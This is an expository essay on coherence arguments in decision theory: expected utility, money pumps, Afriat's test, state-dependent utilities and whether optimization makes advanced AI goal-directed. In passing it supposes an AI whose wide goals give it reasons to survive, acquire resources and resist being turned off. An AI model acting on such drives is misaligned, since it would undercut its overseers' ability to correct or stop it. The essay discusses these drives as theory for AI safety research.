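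In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that every possible agent maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Take any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history of the world. Then give every complete history *h* a utility as follows:

U(h) = 1 if every action the agent takes in *h* is the one its policy prescribes

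U(h) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy gets a utility of 1 whatever chance events occur. No other policy can have an expected utility above 1, so the agent is maximizing expected utility. The argument works for any policy, including that of the agent that pays two pennies to move a switch back and forth, or that of a robot that does nothing but twitch on the floor because a list of random numbers drives its motors.

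The twitching robot has no goals in the ordinary sense. It doesn't gather resources or resist being turned off, and nobody can exploit it, because it has nothing it would trade. Shah disputes the argument that an intelligent system maximizes expected utility and therefore pursues goals. If the twitching robot also maximizes expected utility, then maximizing expected utility doesn't imply pursuing goals. Shah treats the claim that people are likely to build AI that pursues goals as separate, and the robot example doesn't challenge it.

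Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the same freedom with a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. Like the taxi passenger who circles back to Berkeley, this traveller ends up where they started with less money. We don't call the trip a money pump, because we assume the traveller wanted to spend time in Paris. But an observer who sees only journeys and payments can't tell the two cases apart, and could also assume that the taxi passenger enjoys touring three cities.

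Adding dates to the outcomes has the same effect. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These apparently circular trades fit a utility function that ranks a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3.

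The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem still has content because it concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries, including those the agent never faces. An observer, however, sees only one course of events. Shah points out that without probabilities the axioms require little more than transitivity, which we can satisfy by ranking the history that occurred above those that did not.

Grace accepts the construction but thinks people conclude too much from it. A theory can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Grace also argues that a system may look coherent from outside while its internal preferences conflict. Suppose an assistant program buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The person now pays $6 for less than they first had for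 $5. Some utility function fits these purchases, perhaps one that values agreeing to offers. But if the program wants the person to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

In another of Grace's examples, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to move once the couple agrees. The example depends on the car containing people with preferences. Grace acknowledges that it is not obvious what would count as a preference inside a machine, apart from its behaviour. If we follow Bales and treat preferences as dispositions to choose, we can't appeal to an internal conflict that no choice would reveal.

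### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Yudkowsky's examples avoid Shah's problem by stating what the agent wants. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the hospital administrator cares only about how many lives the hospital saves. So if no single price per life fits the administrator's choices, the administrator could save more lives by spending the same money differently.

Yudkowsky then drops the assumption that all lives count equally. Suppose the administrator values one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds, and moves $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. This saves six fewer lives, but it isn't a mistake. To test for mistakes, we now have to count children and old people separately. If no exchange rate between the two groups fits the administrator's choices, some rearrangement of the spending would save more people in one group and no fewer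 in the other.

We could also separate girls from boys, and each further division would let more behaviour pass the test. If every patient is their own category, spending fails only if the same money could have saved all the same people and someone else as well.

Another of the essay's examples has a trader, Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange.

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards |
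|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Eight apples for two oranges | 0 | 3 |
| One orange for two apples | 2 | 2 |
| One orange for three apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice has lost three apples and gained nothing, so her strategy is dominated if she wants more of each fruit. If she enjoys trading, or prefers the apples she ends up with to the ones she began with, she may have lost nothing she cares about. Yudkowsky says that logic alone doesn't prove that all apples have the same utility. Alice's choices are therefore inconsistent given a list of things she wants, and the theorem doesn't supply that list.

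We usually know enough about people to list the outcomes that matter to them. We know, for example, that shoppers like money and that hospitals try to save patients. With an AI, an observer needs some reason to think the listed outcomes are the ones that matter to the system. Researchers who fit utility functions to language models' answers make a similar assumption when they choose which outcomes to ask about.

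### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, fix the outcomes by assuming that the agent values only the state of the world at a final time T. At each step, the agent sees the whole state and acts, and the state and action together determine the next state. The agent's policy can depend only on the current state and the time.

If every final state is equally valuable, every policy is optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case. Suppose a traveller can move each day between any two of Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose, and cares only about where they are on Sunday. Their policy is to stay in whichever city they are in. Staying in Berkeley is optimal only if Berkeley is at least as good as the other two cities. The same goes for San Francisco and San Jose, so the policy is optimal only if all three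 cities are equally good.

The general proof works backwards from the end. The best value the agent can still achieve from state S at time t is:

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that it can reach from S in one step

An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest such value. The proof then has four steps:

1. Suppose that the agent could move to either A or B from each of two states, and that its policy chooses A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice implies that A is at least as valuable as B, and the second implies the reverse. A and B must therefore be equally valuable.
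2. The value of A is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B. These two final states must therefore be equally valuable too.
3. Every inconsistency of this kind adds an equation between two final states. If the equations connect all the final states, they must all have the same value, which is the trivial case.
4. If the equations leave two or more separate groups of final states, the policy's other choices never rank those groups in a circle. We can number the groups from worst to best, and the policy is optimal for those values.

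The theorem also has an approximate version, in which a nearly optimal agent can be inconsistent only between states of nearly equal value.

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to answer the objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. They agree that any policy is optimal if the utility function can reward whatever the agent does at each step. But they say coherence is about utility over something specific, and that it restricts behaviour when the agent is working towards results far from its present decisions. They compare this to electric fields, where any field is possible with the right arrangement of charges, but the possible fields in a region without charges are much more limited.

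The restriction depends on different paths leading to the same state. In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a reader considers an agent that goes to prize room A if it entered by the front door and to prize room B if it entered by the side door. If only the room matters, this policy is optimal only when the prizes are equally good. But if each final state also records which door the agent used, there are four final states instead of two, and the policy is optimal for an agent that likes to walk straight ahead. When no two paths meet, any path from a given starting point is the best way to reach its endpoint.

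Another reader notes that, according to the laws of physics, the present state of the world determines its past. So a wish never to lie is, in principle, equivalent to a very complicated wish about the speeds of air molecules in 2050. The reader considers this irrelevant in practice, because many different histories lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. Someone who cares only about what a ledger says in 2050 can do as they like for years and then alter the ledger. This seems right for ordinary purposes, but it makes the theorem's content depend on how coarsely we describe final states.

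The rule that policies depend only on the current state and time also excludes the kind of agents discussed in the debate about incomplete preferences. An owner who follows Thornley's policy keeps the album because they have already turned down the egg. To represent that owner in the model, we would have to include the refused options in the state, so paths that would otherwise lead to the same state would lead to different ones. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that such owners will complete their preferences.

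Another objection in the discussion is that the model assumes values over final states, while coherence theorems are usually meant to derive utilities from preferences. The reply is that the theorem describes what it takes to optimize something far away. An AI that makes and carries out long-term plans that change distant parts of the world must act approximately as if it maximized a utility function over those parts. Whether an AI will do this is a separate question. The model also contains no uncertainty, so it derives no credences and covers only half of what expected utility requires. Wentworth and Lorell say the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state.

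### Testing purchases for consistency

Economists can test whether a finite record of a shopper's real purchases fits some utility function, using a theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. The test defines outcomes as baskets of goods and assumes that the shopper's tastes don't change and that more is better.

Suppose a shopper makes two purchases:

| Week | Apple price | Orange price | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
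|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 orange | $9 | $6 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 oranges | $9 | $6 |

In week 1, the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket and had $3 left for more fruit. If the shopper was maximizing a utility function that increases with the amount of fruit, the week 1 basket must have higher utility than the week 2 basket. By the same reasoning, the week 2 purchase implies the opposite, so no such utility function fits both purchases.

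The inconsistency also wastes money if the fruit keeps and the shopper doesn't mind which week they buy it in. They could have bought each basket in the other week and had the same five apples and five oranges for $12 instead of $18.

With more purchases, the circle can be longer. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over any other that would have cost no more at the time. Afriat's theorem is that a utility function of the required kind exists if and only if no chain of these preferences leads from one basket to a second that the shopper bought when the first was strictly cheaper. When the purchases pass, we can find a utility *U* for each basket bought and a positive number *λ*, the value of a dollar at the time, such that for any two purchases *s* and *t*:

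U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of purchase *t* − cost of basket *t* at those prices)

These numbers are enough to construct a utility function for all possible baskets. Suppose the shopper had swapped the baskets, buying one apple and four oranges in week 1 and four apples and one orange in week 2. Each would have cost $6, and the other basket would have cost $9, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two. One utility function that fits is the smaller of 2*a* + *o* and *a* + 2*o*, where *a* is the number of apples and *o* the number of oranges. Both baskets score 6, and $6 could not have bought a higher-scoring basket in either week.

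The function √*a* + √*o* also fits, giving each basket a score of 3. But the two functions make different predictions at new prices. If apples cost $3, oranges cost $1 and the shopper has $12, the first function predicts 12 oranges and no apples, while the second predicts one apple and nine oranges. Passing the test shows that some utility function fits the past purchases, but many others may fit them too.

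Passing Afriat's test can also be very weak evidence of consistent preferences. If prices never change and the shopper always spends the whole budget, no pattern of purchases can fail. If we count an apple in week 1 and an apple in week 2 as different goods, the inconsistent shopper passes too. The test is informative because economists decide what the goods are before they look at the purchases, and because a shopper can fail it when prices change enough.

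### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Afriat's shopper knows what each basket contains. When results are uncertain, choices depend on credences as well as utilities, and an observer can't fully separate the two. The farmer from earlier, for example, chooses between rice, millet and maize without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. Rice has a utility of 4 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, millet has 0 in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, and maize has 3 in both.

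Here are two descriptions of this farmer. In the first, the farmer thinks wet and dry years equally likely and has the utilities just given. In the second, they have a credence of 4/5 in a wet year and 1/5 in a dry one, and the original utilities are multiplied by 5/8 in a wet year and by 5/2 in a dry year.

| Crop | Expected utility, first description | Expected utility, second description |
|---|---|---|
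| Rice | (1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 0) = 2 | (4/5 × 2.5) + (1/5 × 0) = 2 |
| Millet | (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 4) = 2 | (4/5 × 0) + (1/5 × 10) = 2 |
| Maize | (1/2 × 3) + (1/2 × 3) = 3 | (4/5 × 1.875) + (1/5 × 7.5) = 3 |

Any crop has the same expected utility for both farmers, because 4/5 × 5/8 and 1/5 × 5/2 both equal 1/2. In general, expected utilities stay the same if we multiply the credence in each state by a positive number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number, as long as the new credences add up to 1. Utilities that vary with the state in this way are called state-dependent. The second farmer expects a wet year but cares four times as much about the harvest in a dry one, perhaps because food is scarce then.

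Betting doesn't settle which description is right. If the utilities measure what a dollar is worth in each kind of year, both farmers will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in a wet year, although one has a credence of 0.5 and the other has 0.8.

Watching the farmers learn doesn't reveal their credences either. Suppose a forecast of rain is twice as likely before a wet year as before a dry one. After hearing it, the first farmer has a credence of 2/3 in a wet year and the second has 8/9. When their credences and utilities are combined, both farmers give a wet year twice the weight of a dry one, so they still make the same choices.

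Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function because it assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state. His axioms ensure that the ranking of prizes doesn't depend on the state, but both farmers satisfy that condition, since each prefers a larger harvest in any year. The theorem further assumes that the differences in utility between prizes are the same in every state, and choices between crops can't confirm this. An observer who sees an AI take extensive precautions may therefore be unable to tell whether it thinks an accident is likely or thinks one would be especially bad.

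### What makes the model informative

Bales concludes that we can't predict anything about an AI's behaviour from the claim that it will maximize expected utility until we limit which utility functions it might have. He adds in a footnote that we must also limit its probabilities, for instance by arguing that an advanced AI's probabilities will roughly match the evidence. The limits have to be plausible too, because an observer who simply assumes that an AI wants money will get definite predictions but have no reason to trust them.

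Bales suggests two sources for such limits. If developers build advanced AI using techniques descended from today's, studying current systems may indicate what later ones will value. The second source is a more abstract argument that an AI will probably have a fairly simple utility function, because simple functions are easier to compute or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. This would count against Shah's function for the twitching robot, which has to specify every twitch.

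Predictions can rule out some behaviour and still be unimportant. Bales gives the example of a utility function that assigns 1 for every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. Like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, an AI with a goal of such wide scope would plausibly have reasons to survive and acquire resources. Showing that advanced AI will have goals of this type would be useful, but the predictions would then depend mostly on what we know about the goals.

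Once we have this knowledge, it may be enough to know that an AI pursues certain goals competently, without adding the expected utility model. Bales thinks this view has some merit, but he would keep the model as one of several, alongside game theory, informal ideas about goals and models from cognitive science. This gives expected utility a smaller role than Omohundro gave it, since the theorems alone would no longer support a forecast.

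### Predicting choices in new conditions

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, ICML 2025) works out how much of an AI's behaviour an observer can predict under favourable assumptions. The main results assume that the AI maximizes expected utility and that the observer knows what it is trying to maximize. They also assume that the AI has accurate beliefs about the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer has enough data to know those effects too, but doesn't know what causal model of the world the AI has learned.

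In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to make as many patients as possible recover. The treatments, called A and B here, have the following results for every 100 patients:

| Blood pressure and result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, recovers | 20 | 40 |
| Healthy, does not recover | 20 | 0 |
| Unhealthy, recovers | 20 | 20 |
| Unhealthy, does not recover | 40 | 40 |

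A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The data don't show how the 60 patients with unhealthy blood pressure would respond to either treatment if the drug corrected it. Treatment B may therefore not be the better choice, even though everyone with healthy blood pressure recovers on it, compared with half on treatment A.

On treatment B, anywhere from none to all of those 60 might recover, for a total of 40 to 100. On treatment A, the total could be from 20 to 80. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the data exactly. In one, treatment B cures 80 patients and treatment A cures 20, while in the other, B cures 40 and A cures 80. The AI may have learned either model, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

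Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when the change sets some variable to a known value. The observer can rule it out if and only if the worst result that the data allow for some other decision is better than the best result they allow for this one. When the AI has no other information about the patient, it will not choose treatment A if:

P(healthy and recovers on B) > P(healthy and recovers on A) + P(unhealthy on A)

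Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails. If 90 of every 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment B. Predictions are more reliable when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

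Another theorem covers an AI that knows the causes of some variable have changed, but not how. The observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the past data contain. Watching the AI in several environments or knowing part of the causal structure can narrow the range of possible choices.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. In the original example, treatment B's expected utility could be as much as 0.4 below treatment A's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI's beliefs are only approximately accurate, by the measure they use, this shortfall could reach 0.55. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of recovery, which agrees with the real one for at least 90% of the patients who recover, their bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, the shortfall could be as large as 1, and the observer can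 learn nothing about the choice from past behaviour.

Behaviour reveals even less about whether an AI considers its own decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair, from the AI's point of view, if the AI's causal model predicts the same utility for a person as it would if that person had belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible both with the AI believing that the predicted utilities are the same and with it believing that they differ greatly. An observer needs evidence about the causal model itself to tell which the AI believes.

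## Whether optimization removes incoherence

Shah's twitching robot maximizes a utility function, but no company would keep it, because developers judge an AI by results they care about, such as finished tasks and satisfied customers. The theorems don't specify which outcomes count as gains or losses, but the processes that shape AI systems do. If incoherence causes losses by those standards, developers and competitors have a reason to remove it. This doesn't establish how much they will remove, since many harmful flaws survive in people, companies and software.

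### The argument from optimization

Yudkowsky gave the fullest case that they will remove it in 2015, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Optimization here means any process that keeps changing or selecting systems to get better results. It includes training, programmers' corrections, competition and a system's changes to itself. The argument has four steps:

1. Violations of coherence correspond to behaviour that leaves an agent worse off, like the taxi rides that end where they began.
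2. Strong and general optimization removes such behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. A violation that people can predict in advance must be cheap to detect, so optimization will already have removed it.
4. If people can't predict any particular violation, they should reason about the system as if it were coherent.

If Thornley and Petersen are right, agents with preferential gaps are an exception to the first step, because they can violate completeness without losing anything.

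The second step doesn't require anyone to know the theorems. An agent with shifting drives may notice that it has spent $150 on taxis and ended up where it started. Its programmers may notice too, and a training process that rewards having money will reinforce behaviour that keeps the $150. Each correction addresses one loss, and together they make the system more coherent.

Arbital describes the fourth step as an implicit assumption and reports no known relevant case where it fails. But being unable to identify which of an AI's choices are incoherent doesn't show that they are all coherent. Treating the AI as coherent may be the best way to predict each choice, yet overstate how consistently it pursues anything over thousands of them. Similarly, an auditor who can't say which entries in a company's accounts are wrong may do best to trust each one individually, but the total may still be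 far off.

### What observers could still notice

The conclusion allows for a good deal of inconsistency. In the earlier example of the helpful lemma, a system might give a mathematical statement a probability of 0.3, then give the statement and the lemma together 0.6. But it need not have assigned both probabilities at once, because if asked about the statement again, it might now give it 0.7.

Arbital considers two versions of the thesis that allow for such lapses. The first is that advanced agents might strictly obey some weaker standard of consistency, suited to reasoners with limited computing power. Arbital calls this plausible but acknowledges a large gap in our knowledge of what the standard would be. It therefore bases the practical implications on the second version, which is that people won't be able to predict any large lapse.

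Even this claim depends on what the observer knows. A mathematician who knows that the lemma leads to a proof can predict that mentioning it will raise the system's answer, unless the system has already thought of it. The thesis therefore holds only if the system is at least as good as its observers at finding relevant considerations.

Arbital's advice is equally modest. It says forecasters should not imagine a generic advanced AI making specific, visible blunders of this kind, and developers should not rely on coherence so heavily that their safety measures fail catastrophically without it. If an incoherent design turned out to be safer, building one might be possible but difficult, because the training process and the AI itself might both work to remove the incoherence.

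### Exceptions to the thesis

Arbital names several ways in which the argument could fail:

- Some incoherence may be harmless. An agent has no reason to spend even a little computing power on removing an inconsistency that never costs it anything.
- The process that produces an agent may overlook one kind of incoherence. The agent would also have to tolerate the flaw, or it would remove it by modifying itself.
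- A system may be powerful without being highly optimized. Developers could run known algorithms with enormous computing power, then prevent the system from changing itself or building other agents.
- There may be a better theory of choice than expected utility that nobody has discovered. Predicting a specific lapse on these grounds would require knowing the theory, and the theory would have to recommend something like the taxi circle.

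In the companion Arbital article *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimization. He argues that the practical ways of producing such an agent tend to involve a great deal of optimization, and also that an agent that powerful would probably go on to optimize itself. A powerful but little-optimized system is possible only if neither happens, and he considers self-optimization harder to prevent.

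A reader of the article wondered what counts as strong and general optimization, and doubted that nearly all sufficiently powerful agents would have undergone it. The term is unclear because even a known algorithm is usually the product of long refinement. Yudkowsky estimates that the argument does not apply in the remaining 25% of cases. A system could still be coherent for other reasons, so 25% is not the probability that powerful AI will be incoherent.

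### Three sources of pressure

Grace points out that coherence arguments can't change an agent by themselves. They describe incentives, which could lead an agent to reform its own preferences, lead the people or processes that create it to make it more coherent, or help coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones.

An AI's makers may want to change it even if it is perfectly coherent. Suppose an AI consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays, and its owner does not. The owner refuses to buy a red ball for $13, and on Tuesday the AI buys one for $15. Each has consistent preferences, but together they spent $2 more than necessary, so the owner has a reason to correct the AI.

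Grace also guesses that an agent indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to become coherent by settling on a price of twelve than by developing a wish to ride a dolphin, although either change could work. The coherent agent will also waste less effort. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its effort undoing its own work, and it would achieve more under any one of them. Grace therefore expects pressure towards coherence to make agents pursue their goals more forcefully.

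This reasoning applies to agents that already have something like preferences, and Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not stopped people from choosing inconsistently between Allais's gambles. But computers have quickly learned to do other things that took people just as long, so human history may be a poor guide to AI.

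### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to reform

In a note, Grace adds that it isn't clear whether an incoherent agent should want to change by its own standards. Suppose an agent is willing to trade a certain book for either $10 or $12, in either direction. Someone can sell it the book for $12 and buy it back for $10, leaving it $2 poorer. But the agent was indifferent to each trade, and would have been just as willing to make them in reverse and gain $2. Its preferences imply that $10, the book and $12 are all equally good. Repeating the trades links any two sums of money in the same way, along with everything the agent would exchange for money. An agent that values all of these equally has no more reason to become coherent than to become less so.

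The reply is that real agents do not treat everything as equal. The taxi traveller, for example, clearly prefers being in Berkeley with $150 to being there without it. Arbital relies on this comparison when it predicts that even an incoherent agent may recognize the waste. However, the traveller also has three preferences that each favour taking a ride, and nothing in them determines which to give up. Grace guesses that incoherent creatures often do want to reform in practice, and that how they do it depends on their design.

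Bales shows that making an agent's preferences coherent can lead to results that are worse by the agent's own standards. Imagine an AI that plans trips for a user and is training its successor. Like the user, it prefers the user to visit Berkeley over San Jose, San Jose over San Francisco, and San Francisco over Berkeley. To be coherent, the successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose it ranks San Jose first, San Francisco second and Berkeley last. It will then pay to move the user from Berkeley to San Jose, which the first AI would regard as paying for a worse result. Any other ranking would cause the same problem with at least one pair of cities.

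The puzzle is less serious for the other two sources of pressure, developers and competition. A developer who is paying for the taxi rides does not share the AI's circular preferences and can see the money is gone. Competition can eliminate a wasteful agent even if the agent sees nothing wrong with itself. The case for increasing coherence is therefore stronger when it relies on developers and rivals than when it relies on an AI's wish to reform.

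### When nobody exploits the flaw

Bales argues that even developers may have little to gain from making an AI fully coherent, because immunity to exploitation that never happens has no benefit. For instance, someone could exploit an AI's circular preferences about a rare mineral only if they knew about those preferences, wanted to take advantage of them and had some of the mineral to trade.

Someone trying to take an AI's money could also use methods that don't depend on inconsistent preferences. Fraudsters usually take people's money by giving them false information, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than those they trade with. An AI that satisfied all four axioms would still be vulnerable to both. Developers might protect an AI better by improving its understanding of financial markets than by removing the last inconsistencies from its preferences.

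Companies provide some evidence for this view. Many face fierce competition, but their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each director's own preferences are consistent.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | San Jose | Berkeley | San Francisco |
| Bob | Berkeley | San Francisco | San Jose |
| Carol | San Francisco | San Jose | Berkeley |

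Two of the three board members prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, two prefer San Francisco to San Jose, and two prefer San Jose to Berkeley, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Bales infers that the resulting vulnerability either does little harm in practice or has benefits that outweigh it. A board can also protect itself without changing how it votes, by refusing to reopen settled questions, much as Thornley's egg owner refuses to accept a worse version of an option they already turned down.

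A democracy can show a similar pattern over time, when one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not forbid this, because they apply to preferences at a single time. An agent that foresees its preferences changing has a reason to bargain with its later self, since a compromise could serve both better than each undoing the other's work. But this argument relies on foresight and bargaining, which the theorem does not cover.

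One reply to Bales is that an agent can lose without meeting an exploiter, if ordinary events present it with a losing sequence of choices. Bales accepts this but thinks it justifies protecting only against the sequences that are likely to occur. He also allows that an AI might be easier to exploit than a person, since an adversary might get access to its code.

The objection weakens Arbital's thesis less than it weakens the claim that AI will be fully coherent. The flaws that people can foresee are the ones human adversaries could exploit, so developers have the most reason to fix them. A foreseeable flaw that nobody can profit from and that causes no waste falls under Arbital's exception for harmless incoherence.

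### The cost of computation

Coherence also takes computing power. Expected utility is a sum over possible states of the world, and the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact the agent takes into account. With 300 such facts, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. Bales cites some researchers who argue that merely acting as if maximizing expected utility is just as hard, because an agent that always chose correctly must have solved the same problem in some way.

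Bales does not consider this decisive. An agent can make the calculation manageable by describing the world more coarsely, although it then misses details that may matter. It can also use shortcuts that come close to maximizing expected utility, so the theory still models its behaviour well. Arbital's argument also allows for the difficulty of the calculation, since it predicts that optimization will remove incoherence only when a better alternative is easy to compute.

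The objection therefore implies that the price of computing limits how coherent AI will be. As computing gets cheaper, removing more inconsistencies becomes worthwhile. Developers could restrict an AI's computing power for safety, but a competitor who did not might gain a large advantage.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits, so he rejects the premise that advanced AI will avoid all exploitation. He thinks a weaker version may hold, in which optimization makes AI behave more like an agent that can't be exploited. This effect would be stronger in situations the AI is likely to face, and strongest where exploitation is a serious risk. So he thinks an AI might act as if it maximized expected utility in most of its dealings with people, which is close to Arbital's prediction.

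### Capable but inconsistent systems

Optimization could even make AI less coherent. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes a "hot mess theory of intelligence", in which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He argues that acting only to maximize one utility function is an extremely strong constraint, which becomes harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. Bales mentions a similar argument that many animal species come closer than people do to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because an agent that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) concludes that scale alone seems unlikely to remove the inconsistency in language models' errors, although inconsistent errors are not the same as preferences that break the axioms.

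Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "coherence", which *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (tsvibt, 2022) distinguishes. Counting-down coherence is the absence of waste, compared with an ideally efficient agent. Counting-up coherence is the ability to combine skills and actions to produce a large effect, compared with a rock that can do nothing. A company that grows from ten employees to a hundred thousand may gain counting-up coherence because it can achieve far more, while losing counting-down coherence because its departments increasingly work against each other.

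Money pumps and Dutch books concern waste, so a system could become very powerful without becoming harder to exploit. But tsvibt argues that enough counting-up coherence starts to look like the absence of waste. For example, a person's hand may adjust to an object that is heavier at one end, yet the same person may push the object too far over the edge of a table because it looks symmetrical. Using the knowledge in both situations would add an ability and remove an inconsistency. It would also be a coincidence if a system's methods of improvement stopped working at exactly the point where it had learned to do extremely difficult things. This is a reason to expect fewer visible mistakes from more capable systems. It is a weaker reason to expect one utility function, because the parts of a system can share knowledge and still pursue different goals.

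Developers train AI systems by rewarding performance on particular tasks. Bales notes that a system may therefore come close to maximizing expected utility only in conditions similar to those it trained in. Training on a wide enough range of tasks might instead produce a system that explicitly maximizes some utility function in all conditions, including unfamiliar ones where nobody can predict what it will value.

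In online discussions in 2025 and 2026, defenders of the thesis argued that long tasks require coherence. A system that works on a building project for months can't keep changing its mind about the plan, and AI companies are working hard to lengthen the tasks their systems can complete. Sceptics answered that a system can stay on course during a task without having one goal across all tasks. The same model might spend a week cutting one company's costs and another week planning a rival's expansion, and be consistent within each. They added that people who want to achieve more usually study, earn money or make useful contacts rather than try to reconcile everything they want, which can take a lifetime.

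The defenders make the stronger case about behaviour within a long task, since a system that undoes its own work will fail. Their case is weaker about what a model will pursue when nobody has given it a task. Some defenders also argue that any parts of a mind with long-term aims will gradually take control from the parts without them. That depends on whether training rewards long-term aims, and it may reward short-term ones more.

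### Goals that depend on context

A more basic objection is that intelligent systems may not have fixed goals. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023) defines strong coherence as choosing whatever maximizes the expected value of a single, fixed utility function over states of the world. The essay, which DragonGod describes as low-confidence speculation, argues that people and animals do not work this way and that AI produced by deep learning probably won't either. It draws on shard theory, which treats values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts and that reinforcement strengthens or weakens.

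DragonGod's main evidence comes from evolution. Friendship, play and fear presumably spread because they helped animals survive and reproduce. But people value friendship for its own sake, not as a means of having more descendants. Strong selection for one result therefore produced creatures with many separate values, where the theory of fixed goals might have predicted a single aim. This shows that optimization can create capable agents without strong coherence, although it doesn't show that stronger or longer optimization would leave them that way.

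A coherent agent can care about whole histories, as Shah's construction illustrates. Grace counts the AI researcher Richard Ngo among those who agree with Shah on the limits of these arguments. Someone who wants a lighthouse lamp to burn every night for a century cares about a history, and the world at the end of that century may contain no record of whether the lamp did so. Many people's moral rules, such as keeping promises, also concern how they act and not only what results. Removing such an agent's inconsistencies would not make it care only about final states.

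One reader of DragonGod's essay suggested a middle position, in which agents will tend to resolve conflicts among the things they currently care about. But they will not want to become maximizers of a single utility function, because that change would conflict with their existing values. DragonGod makes a similar point by asking whether readers would take a pill that gave them one simple utility function to maximize. Most people would presumably refuse, even if they would be glad to stop wasting money.

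Another reader replied that agents who would refuse the pill might still build a machine that maximizes a fixed utility function. DragonGod answered that people can produce sophisticated AI only through search processes such as training, which do not yield such machines, and that this will remain true of future systems. The reader thought people might be limited to these processes for only a few more years, and that anyone with a capable system could put it in a loop that generates plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best one. The reader considered this possible, though inefficient and a very bad idea for most goals.

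## Why a coherent agent cannot foresee the direction of its updates

An agent without a single fixed goal can still have coherent beliefs, and coherence limits how it can expect those beliefs to change. If an agent obeys the laws of probability and expects to conditionalize, its present credence in a claim equals the probability-weighted average of the credences it might have after learning something. Writers on AI call this rule conservation of expected evidence, and mathematicians call it the law of iterated expectations.

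### The average of possible future credences

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow and is about to check a barometer. Its credence that the barometer will have fallen is 0.4. Its credence in rain is 0.8 given a fall and 0.3 given no fall.

1. If it rains, it will rain either with a fall or without one, and not both. By the addition law, Cr(rain) = Cr(rain and fall) + Cr(rain and no fall).
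2. Each term on the right is the credence in a reading multiplied by the credence in rain given that reading. So Cr(rain) = (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5.
3. An agent that conditionalizes will have a credence of 0.8 if it sees a fall and 0.3 if it doesn't. The sum in the second step is therefore the average of its possible future credences.

This agent is certain that its credence will move. It has a 0.4 chance of rising by 0.3 and a 0.6 chance of dropping by 0.2, so the expected rise and the expected drop are both 0.12 and cancel. An agent that will look out of the window tomorrow can even be sure that its credence will end up near 0 or 1, but the probability it assigns to ending up near 1 must about equal its present credence.

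The two directions also need not be equally likely. Before an inspection, an engineer might be 90% confident that a bridge is sound. There is a 90% chance that the inspector will find nothing, which would raise the engineer's confidence to 98%, and a 10% chance that the inspector will find a crack, which would lower it to 18%. The engineer can expect a rise and will usually be right. But the possible fall is nine times as large as the possible rise, so the average confidence after the inspection, weighted by these chances, is still 90%.

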